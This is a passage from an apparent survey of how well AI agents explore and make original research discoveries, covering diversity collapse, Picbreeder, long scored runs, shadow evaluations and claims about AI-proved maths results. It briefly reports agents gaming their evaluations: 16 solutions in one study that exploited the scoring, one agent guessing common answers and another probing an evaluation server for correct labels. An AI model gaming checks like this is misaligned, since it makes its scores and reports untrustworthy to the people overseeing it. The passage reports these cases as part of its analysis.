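Diversity collapse is the tendency of one or more models to give similar answers when many different ones are possible. One likely cause is preference training, in which developers train a model to produce the answers people rate more highly. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers that the model was already likely to give before this training, even when the alternatives are equally correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias.

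A simple calculation shows how a mild preference can have a large effect. Let π(y) be the probability of answer y before preference training and r(y) its reward. In the standard mathematical description, the trained model gives y a probability proportional to

π(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. If raters' taste for the familiar adds α ln π(y) to the reward, then among equally good answers the new probability is proportional to π(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. Take three equally good research ideas with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and let α/β be 2. After training, the probabilities are about 78%, 17% and 5%. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the model would only learn the same bias more accurately.

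However, collapse is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that output can be too varied or not varied enough, depending on the model and the data, and that further training can correct either problem. Preference training also can't be the only cause of narrow research ideas. Null results are missing from the training text itself, and Shahhosseini and colleagues cite evidence that better literature search often makes a model's output less varied, because the model relies too heavily on what it has just read.

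#### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known claim that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). In its main example, 25 models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor about time. The paper reported that the answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and classified each answer by what it compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, while 35 other comparisons were rarer. In responses shared by the original team, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers were extremely concentrated, but around one idea instead of two. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

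Their more important objection is that the baseline was too weak. *Artificial Hivemind* counted two answers as convergent if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.8, and it compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Neither study collected answers from people, so we can't tell from them whether models' answers are more alike than people's would be. Tang and Yang's comparison is stronger in this respect because it includes human papers from the same research areas.

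#### Asking for several answers at once

If a model's most likely answer is always the same, a user can ask for several answers instead. In verbalised sampling, which needs no retraining, the user asks the model to list several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A developer might also request ten explanations for a failed training run, each with its probability, and test one with a low probability.

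The stated probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalised sampling with just asking for many answers, on simple questions with many possible answers. The table gives the share of those answers that each model covered when it could list up to 50.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own request for many answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
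| The same request, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Instructions in the system prompt, without probabilities | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| Original verbalised-sampling instructions | 79.2% | 68.6% |

Adding probabilities raised coverage by up to 7.2 percentage points, but in one case lowered it by 5.5. The wording of the request affected coverage more than adding probabilities did. Both models are old, and a list of correct answers to a simple question is much easier to check than a list of research directions.

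Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, as measured by embeddings. Developers can also reward unusual answers during training, but Shahhosseini and colleagues note that such methods do well in storytelling and struggle in science, where an idea also has to fit the evidence.

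## Testing whether agents explore on their own during long tasks

Researchers have to watch an agent work for hours or days to learn whether it will try something different after its first experiments fail, or pursue a surprising result that nobody asked about. A list of proposals only shows what the agent thinks of at the start. Researchers have run these longer tests by giving agents no goal, a fixed metric to improve, or an open research question.

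### No goal: agents on Picbreeder

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder, the website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. They replaced the people with vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. Most of the experiments in this May 2026 study used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A session works like this:

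1. The agent sees 100 images from the shared archive, including the top-rated, the newest and some random ones. It continues from one of them or starts afresh.
2. The program shows it 15 variations, and the agent picks one or more as parents of the next 15.
3. After 20 generations, the agent publishes one image and gives it a title.
4. Separate copies of the model regularly rate images in the archive, which affects what later agents see.

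The prompt sets no target picture. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the team repeated every setting six times. At first the agents could publish whenever they liked, but they published very quickly and ended their sessions. The team therefore fixed each session at 20 generations, slightly below the human average, so the agents explored for that long only because they had to.

Earle and colleagues compared the archives with the human one on four measures. Recall is how well the closest image in the archive matches each of 1,824 everyday nouns. Visual coverage is how widely the images spread in an embedding space, and semantic coverage is the same measure applied to model-written, one-sentence captions. Tree balance is low when most images descend from a few others.

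| Who chose the images | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Agents, default setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Agents, with a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Agents with no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Agents that remember ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
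| Agents with 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| A program choosing at random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

The default agents, which remember one earlier step, came close to people on recall. But their archives were hardly more varied than those of a program that chose everything at random. The agents kept producing small variations on the same few forms, such as foxes and fishbones. The random program gets the highest tree balance because it branches evenly, so a high score on that measure isn't a sign of creativity.

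When a program made a quarter of the selection steps at random, coverage rose and recall held steady, but the images became less sharp. More randomness lowered recall. Even with the added randomness, the agents kept branching from the same few images, which the paper calls "stubborn favoritism".

More memory didn't reliably help. Agents with no memory published duplicates, and remembering one step prevented much of this. Agents that remembered ten steps did worse than those that remembered one, and several of their archives filled with near-identical soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suggest that a long history leads an agent to reinforce its own earlier choices. Agents that remembered the whole session recovered most of the lost coverage, but their prompt also asked them to explain how each published image differed from the archive, so the extra memory may not explain the improvement.

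The largest gains in coverage came from giving the agents different personalities, which another model wrote. With ten personalities, agents tended to stick to their own part of the archive. One, whose prompt described a search for the red of terracotta clay, published many near-identical swatches of that colour. With 1,000 personalities, an agent would rarely find its own kind of image among the 100 on offer, so it probably had to build on something it wouldn't otherwise have chosen. Agents in this setting matched people on semantic coverage.

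That match is less impressive because 10–20% of the images in these archives were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. If the captioning model described similar noise in many different ways, semantic coverage would rise without the archive containing more ideas, which is the noisy television problem again.

*The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary by Sakana AI, which did much of the work, concludes that people are better than agents at turning lucky accidents into discoveries. One example compares the ancestors of two similar pictures of cars. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The agents' line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car. The team picked this pair to compare, so it can illustrate the difference but can't show how large it is.

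The agents' search still had one of the benefits that Woolley and Stanley saw in searching without a target. Sakana AI reports that perturbing the network behind a skull the agents evolved changes the picture smoothly. That network was less fractured than one trained directly to draw a skull, but more fractured than the one that people evolved.

The human archive came from a large crowd over about eight years, whereas each agent archive came from copies of one model. The comparison is therefore unfair as a test of individual creativity, but it resembles a developer's choice between a research community and many copies of one agent. A newer model didn't close the gap, as Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and focused more narrowly on perfecting particular images.

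### A fixed score: 756 runs on 36 tasks

When a task is scored, an agent can measure its progress, but it still has to decide when to abandon an approach. Li and colleagues gave seven models 36 scored tasks, including speeding up GPU programs and fine-tuning small models. Each model tried each task three times, with a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted each model's best solution to each task into one of eight categories, and people checked every solution it labelled novel.

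Of the 252 solutions, 111 stacked several established techniques, and this was the most common type for every model. Only three counted as novel, compared with the 16 that exploited the evaluation, half of which came from GPT-5.5. The novel solutions were:

- GLM-5.2 designed a circuit that compares numbers without any spare working bits. It combined gates that swap two bits depending on a third with a standard algebraic way of writing logic functions.
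- Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video from optical flow, then corrected the remaining errors.
- LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits of its weights as possible. The usual method ranks individual bits by their estimated effect. LongCat instead found a few bits in the layers that rescale the network's signals, where a small change disrupts everything downstream.

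All three belong on the third rung of the ladder, where an agent applies known parts using an insight specific to the task. None introduced a new component, and the tasks didn't allow agents to pose a new question. Neither of the two models with the highest peak scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, produced any of the three, but three cases are too few to show whether ability and novelty are correlated.

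The count of three may be too low, because Li and colleagues told the judge to choose an ordinary category when in doubt, and people reviewed only the solutions it labelled novel, so they would have missed any it overlooked. The count may also be too high. Li and colleagues left out worked examples of novelty so that the judge wouldn't look for matches, but their list of signs included an example very close to LongCat's solution. The analysis also covers only the final solution from the highest-scoring attempt at each task, so it would miss an unusual idea that an agent explored and dropped, or submitted in a lower-scoring attempt.

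#### What happened during the runs

Agents had instructions to use their whole time budget and not to stop at the first improvement, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 stopped after little more than an hour on average. Gemini made only about 2.5 scored versions per run, and its first already reached 84% of its eventual best score, so an agent can have a strong first idea and still explore very little. Claude Opus 4.7 made almost 12 scored versions per run. Its first reached 53% of its eventual best score, and later versions closed 53% of the gap between that first version and a perfect score.

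Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent's history holds it back. Around the middle of a run, they copied the current solution and gave it to a fresh agent, without the notes or code comments. They then compared the two agents' next versions. For six of the seven models, the original agent's version scored higher on average, by 0.04 to 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sometimes the fresh agent did better. On a cryptography task, DeepSeek V4 Pro had tried the stronger algorithm once, found it slow and abandoned it. The fresh copy, which had no memory of this, tried the algorithm, implemented it correctly and overtook the original. On the bit-flipping task, GLM-5.2 kept refining one approach, while its fresh copy switched to a bolder version of the same idea and did clearly better. Erasing the history would usually be a mistake, but a developer could give a fresh agent the current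 solution and compare the results.

Agents with a fixed score can also question the assumptions behind a task, though they may do so late. In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to choose training examples to make a small model better at following instructions, with the training settings fixed. The agent spent about six rounds trying to reproduce an apparent improvement from a test on only 50 questions. The full test then showed that fine-tuning with these settings made the model worse, whichever examples the agent chose. At best, the agent could match the original model by training on eight examples. It wrote in its notes that it identified the settings as the problem in round 13 of 15 and could have done so by round 5.

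### One agent and about a hundred experiments

An agent may explore differently over weeks than over hours. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (August 2026), a single agent spent about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours designing an image-recognition network. The network could use attention only between channels (the features it extracts), not between positions in the image. Most known techniques for such networks assume attention between positions, so the agent couldn't follow a standard recipe.

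One early idea produced roughly 80% of the total gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark. The agent then tried dozens of ideas with little effect. Progress resumed after people gave it access to research papers and let it edit the code, but they made several changes at once, so it isn't clear which one helped.

The agent preferred small, safe changes. The study attributes this mostly to the workflow, which had the same keep-or-revert rule as autoresearch. Under that rule, a bold idea that needs two or three rounds of repair is discarded after the first. The study attributes the rest to the agent's caution after bold ideas failed and its reliance on papers it already knew. This was a single run, and separating these causes would require runs with different rules.

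People also prompted some of the agent's bolder ideas. When progress stalled, they told it to put structural changes ahead of tuning. Later they required a "bold structural hypothesis" and listed five possible directions, and the agent tried versions of all five. It made one less conventional finding itself, that a standard design choice was wrong for this unusual kind of network. The run shows that an agent can develop new directions for weeks, but it gives much weaker evidence that the agent would have looked for them unprompted.

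### An open question: shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation, in which they gave agents a research question but no score to improve. The researchers who wrote two unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' answers as if for a conference. One question was whether a language model's persona can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when new data is making a model for tabular data less accurate.

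Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 for calls to the model. It also had GPU time and full access to the web. The authors gave these grades:

| Criterion | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

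The personas paper received its highest grade for originality. Its reviewer, David Africa, thought the approach seemed new, although it relied mostly on earlier work. He objected mainly to the paper's arbitrary choices of traits, data and measures, its unclear writing and its lack of a practical use.

#### Good first ideas, quickly dropped

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tabular data, confirmed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. The agents differed from the experts in what they did after their first ideas failed.

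Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. It tried one, saw basic positive results and ended its exploration after five hours. The other agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never changed its approach to the problem again.

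The order of the experiments made this worse. The agents started with their boldest hypothesis, tested it on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, and moved on to a safer one when the test failed. Suppose such a test detects a real effect only 30% of the time. An agent that runs it once will drop a correct idea 70% of the time. If it runs three independent tests, the chance that all of them miss the effect is 34%. An agent that rejects ideas after one weak test will tend to end up with its least ambitious idea, even if the bolder ones were right.

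#### Caveats instead of new designs

The agents could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues note that the reviews listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents treated both kinds as about equally important.

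The agents changed course in small ways, by rerunning experiments and adding checks, but neither started the project over. They could have given the question to a fresh copy of the model that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but they rarely did, even though they routinely used such copies for other work. Money wasn't the obstacle, since both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

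The personas agent came closest to a real change of direction near the end, when it used the extra day to spend nine hours testing a new method on three GPUs. The method failed decisively, and the agent recorded the result and stopped. This shows that the agent could take a larger risk, but it didn't follow up on the failure, even though both agents finished with hours to spare.

#### A second model, and the limits of the test

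Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and report nearly all the same failures. But while the Claude agents had stopped exploring too early, this agent spent most of its $3,000 budget moving between hypotheses. It began to scale up a promising one only when the money was nearly gone, which left too little to develop it. The whole budget lasted just over two days. Telling every agent to explore for longer would have made this agent's problem worse.

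Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than usual. However, their grades don't affect the evidence from the logs, which record when each agent dropped its hypotheses and how much of its budget it left unspent.

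The logs are also open to interpretation. The study's core team includes people who doubt that runaway self-improvement is near, and the coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or simply became locked in. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had no answer, which may have encouraged the tabular-data agent to settle for a negative result.

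### Letting the system choose the idea: The AI Scientist

Sakana AI's AI Scientist also generates its own research ideas, whereas the shadow evaluations gave agents their questions. Its second version, from 2025, proposes a topic for a workshop-sized paper, investigates it through a branching tree of experiments and writes up the results, without needing people to supply template code.

According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, three of the system's papers went through blind review at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the bar for acceptance, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. This shows that the system could turn an idea into a paper that reviewers found acceptable, but it is weak evidence of novelty, because a workshop can accept a sound paper that makes only a small advance.

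Review decisions are also partly random. NeurIPS, another leading conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a weak paper had a hypothetical 25% chance of passing review, at least one of three such papers would pass 58% of the time.

The result also doesn't show how many papers the system wrote to produce those three. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can generate papers cheaply and report only the successes. If people choose which papers to submit, they supply some of the research taste the test is supposed to measure. In a fairer test, developers would submit a random sample of everything the system wrote, or publish the full list and explain each choice.

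### Is it the model or the scaffold?

If agents explore poorly because of their scaffolds, developers could fix the problem without a better model. But switching to another general-purpose scaffold seems to do little. Li and colleagues ran three models with different general-purpose scaffolds, and no model's average best score varied by more than 0.035. The scaffolds mainly affected how consistently a model did well.

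A rule aimed at exploration can have a larger effect. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve the scaffold for LongCat-2.0. One of Claude's additions interrupted the agent after every five new versions with a prompt to consider whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger change. On one task, the agent then stopped refining its Python code and rewrote the program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The complete scaffold, which also protected the best version so far, raised average scores by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop it and by 0.06 on similar ones. It made no clear difference on other kinds of task.

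A rule works less well if the agent can waive it. Kirgis and colleagues set a minimum exploration time of 48 hours, but another copy of the model could declare the exploration sufficient before then. After their pilot runs, they also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't fix the underlying problems. In Earle and colleagues' study, the program enforced the 20-generation session length, so the agents couldn't end sessions early. This made them search for longer, but they stuck to particular images as much as before.

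Stronger models may still produce different results. In the shadow evaluations, turning on Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning improved its literature reviews and writing, but it still failed in the same ways. Opus 4.8 wasn't Anthropic's strongest model, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't fairly test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan a larger set of shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

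## Checking claims that an AI system made an original discovery

A shadow evaluation records every hypothesis an agent dropped, but announcements of AI discoveries rarely include such records. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, summarises a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao described what is usually missing. People announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the cost. They also leave unclear how much they guided the system and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

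### Six things to check

1. The question. Find out who posed it. If people did, the system can reach the fourth rung of the ladder, a new method, but not the fifth, a new question.
2. The verifier. Find out whether a program could check the answer. If so, the system could afford many wrong attempts, and its success is weaker evidence about research where an expert has to judge each one.
3. The key idea. Look for it in the literature, in the prompt and in anything else people gave the system.
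4. The failures. Count the failed attempts and their cost. Ten successes in 20 attempts mean something very different from ten in 4,000.
5. The check. Establish who checked the result and exactly what they checked, since a correct formal proof can sit beside a paper that argues something else.
6. The rung. Compare each part of the result with published work, and place it on the ladder only after that.

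The third item alone would have prevented an embarrassment in October 2025, when an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the problems came from a website run by another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, who explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed.

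### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Bloom later worked with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, on a test that covers most of the checklist. He picked 68 of Erdős's conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no human help or internet access.

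In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures in the fixed-budget run, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports less systematic attempts, many with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved, compared with roughly $10,000 in the fixed-budget run. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none.

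These figures went out of date quickly. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them by a newer OpenAI model. But that list includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, so its total can't be compared with the score of two.

#### What the proofs contain

Bloom's notes on Astra's five solutions describe the ideas as well as the results. He calls the proof of the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture "surprisingly short and elegant". The conjecture concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with some pairs joined by edges. It states that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices, where a tree is a connected graph without loops.

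The proof counts one thing in two ways. Let m be the number of edges. List the vertices in some order v₁, …, vₙ, and count the pairs of an ordering and a position j for which an edge joins v₁ and vⱼ. Over all orderings, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! such pairs. For any tree T with k vertices, an inductive argument shows that

2m(n − 1)! ≤ C(T) + (k − 2)n!

where C(T) counts the pairs in which the first j vertices contain a copy of T that starts at v₁. If the graph contains no copy of T, C(T) is zero and the inequality reduces to m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than that must therefore contain T.

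The proof counts something in two ways, which is a standard technique, and its insight is the choice of what to count. On this description, the proof belongs on the third rung, which is for work that uses known parts through an insight specific to the task.

Astra's proofs also varied more than the research on diversity collapse might suggest. Another problem concerned how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved a lower bound proportional to log n. Astra solved the problem in all four attempts, using what Bloom considers three distinct arguments, the best of which raised the bound to order √n. But its two disproofs of a third conjecture were essentially the same, and Bloom stresses that he has examined them only superficially.

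That third conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Astra constructed a correct counterexample using matrices. While trying to understand it, Bloom recast the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural and other mathematicians may find easier to use.

Bloom considers the proof of a fifth problem the hardest of all, and he expects that working out how it relates to earlier research will take time. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. A Lean check establishes whether a proof is correct, but expert readers still have to judge whether it is novel.

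### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems they address and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them. This figure only approximates the model's success rate, because some results are partial and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only those it judged significant.

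People posed the problems but may have contributed little else to most of the proofs. OpenAI attributes almost all the results to a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't confirm how much guidance the model had on the others.

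#### What has been checked

Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it will be more informative once experts have read the rest. One mathematician tried to read the paper on a favourite problem of his and found it unintelligible, as a colleague recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

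Lean can't confirm that a formal statement expresses the original problem, so a person has to check the translation. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet done this for the release. A Lean proof may also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, probably by a different argument. The Lean check therefore supports the claim that the model found a solution, but it doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

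OpenAI announced further results on October 26, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical basis. It has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists but hasn't published it, so nobody else can yet apply most of the checklist.

#### What mathematicians say about the ideas

The most celebrated result in the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all of these zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier work had excluded only a narrowing strip at the edge of the possible range. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich says in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) that a person who did this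 would get an "instant Fields Medal".

This result is among the best verified in the release. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistranslation. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check.

The proof's originality is harder to assess. Leech and colleagues report that it introduces a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers survive a set of exclusions. But the paper presenting the proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote one person who found "nothing much" original in it. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, thought nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the full hypothesis. Both could be right, since Calegari was commenting on the result and the other person on the methods.

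The record of how the model found this proof is also less detailed than for most of the others. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that the proof didn't come from the standard procedure and that people edited the text for readability. The three-hour figure therefore doesn't apply to this proof.

Another manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole-number solutions. They could not extend that result to fractions because nobody had found a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof does not need that definition. This is a real change of approach, but the proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed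 by October 10.

### Where the key idea came from

OpenAI's earlier batch of ten results, from August 2026, shows how much the third item on the checklist can change a claim. OpenAI first said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting proofs used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI also didn't disclose how many problems the model had failed to solve.

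One of the ten was about games in which the players share quantum entanglement, and how fast their chance of winning falls when they have to win many copies at once. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the new proof starts where his paper stopped and overcomes the limits of his strategy with techniques "probably known" to specialists in other fields. This fits the second or third rung. Yuen had hoped to take this sort of step himself, and GPT-5.5 had made little progress when he tried it on the problem a month earlier.

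A system can also get the key idea from its users. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a research group in Copenhagen says it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have received the most important part of the discovery in its prompt.

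The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, since "helped discover" could mean many things. A dated record of the conversations would show what the group supplied and what Claude added. If the researchers had already identified the system and explained what it does, Claude might only have confirmed their finding. If they supplied puzzling data and Claude proposed the explanation, it contributed an idea, though the group would still have chosen the question. Until such a record is public, we can't place the case on the ladder. A laboratory test could show whether the explanation is correct, but not who thought of it first.

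### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested agents on alignment research, which aims to make AI models behave as people intend. In the August 2026 study that included the surprise filter on proposals, people chose ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Claude agents then looked for training methods that would fix each failure without making the model less capable. Anthropic reports that the agents succeeded on all ten.

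The agents could score their own attempts on benchmarks, so verification was nearly as convenient as in autoresearch. To guard against overfitting, Anthropic tested the best methods on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models more than four times as large. The methods still worked, which makes it much less likely that the agents had merely exploited the original scores.

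The study also compared the agents with ideas from 28 human researchers. On deception, the agents' method closed 85% of the gap between the starting model and a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20%. Anthropic credits the agents' result to iterative testing. If the human ideas didn't go through as many rounds of revision, the comparison reflects the extra testing as well as the quality of the ideas. Either way, it doesn't measure originality, because a method can succeed or fail whether or not it is new.

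The earlier weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues had a similar design, and its agents recovered 97% of a performance gap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the study as a step towards supervising models that are smarter than people. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of $18,000.

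*Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, an outside summary of the study, reports that giving nine copies of one model different starting prompts kept them from all pursuing the same idea and led to more breakthroughs. That would agree with the Picbreeder experiment, where agents with 1,000 personalities explored more widely than the default agents. But the summary is secondhand and gives no figures, so it only weakly supports varying the prompts.

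The same summary describes agents gaming the task. One guessed the most common answers to maths questions, and another probed the evaluation server for the correct labels. A proof checker like Epoch AI's is designed to resist such tricks, but a benchmark score in AI research can rise for reasons unrelated to the method.

### New methods, but no new questions

The evidence supports different rungs for different cases.

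| Case | Rung the evidence supports | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture | Known parts used through an insight | An earlier paper that uses the same count |
| Zero-free region of the zeta function | Possibly a new method | Experts finding that the sieve is a variant of an older one |
| Quantum game theorem | Recombination, or known parts used through an insight | Tracing each technique to its source |
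| Enzyme system | Can't be placed | A dated record of what the Copenhagen group shared |
| Fixes for ten alignment failures | Can't be placed | Experts comparing the fixes with published training methods |

The later effects of a result matter when judging its originality, as do its parts. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. Under Cao and Yang's standard, this combination opens a new research direction, even though all its parts were old.

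None of these cases shows an AI system posing a new research question. People chose the Erdős conjectures, the 4,000 problems and the ten alignment failures. A long proof does involve posing smaller questions, because the prover has to decide which intermediate statements are worth proving. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statements is often much harder than proving them. The model must have done some of this work to produce its longer proofs. But it could judge intermediate statements by whether they helped prove the final theorem, and a researcher choosing a direction for a field has no such guide.

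### Research without a proof checker

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. Verification matters because wrong papers can outnumber correct ones even after a fairly accurate review. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, gets 372 right, and produces a plausible paper for every attempt. A human reviewer who accepts 90% of the correct papers and 10% of the wrong ones would accept about 335 correct papers and 363 wrong ones. The reviewer's error rates here are invented. With the same error rates, an even larger share of the accepted papers would be wrong if the model got fewer problems right.

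There is a good argument that the ability could still carry over to other fields. More than half of OpenAI's October results came without a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI has withdrawn only three manuscripts so far. If most of the others hold up, the model can judge a long argument well without a formal check on every step, and that skill should help in any field.

However, a mathematical conjecture also specifies what would count as an answer, which an open question in AI research usually doesn't. When Kirgis and colleagues' agent studied personas, it had to choose the traits, data and measures itself, and the reviewer objected to its choices. Anthropic's alignment studies are closer to AI research than the proofs are, but people had still made these choices before the agents began. The successes therefore suggest that agents could solve research problems that people have already turned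 into a reliable test, but they are much weaker evidence that agents could decide what to test.

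## Tracing where past advances in AI came from

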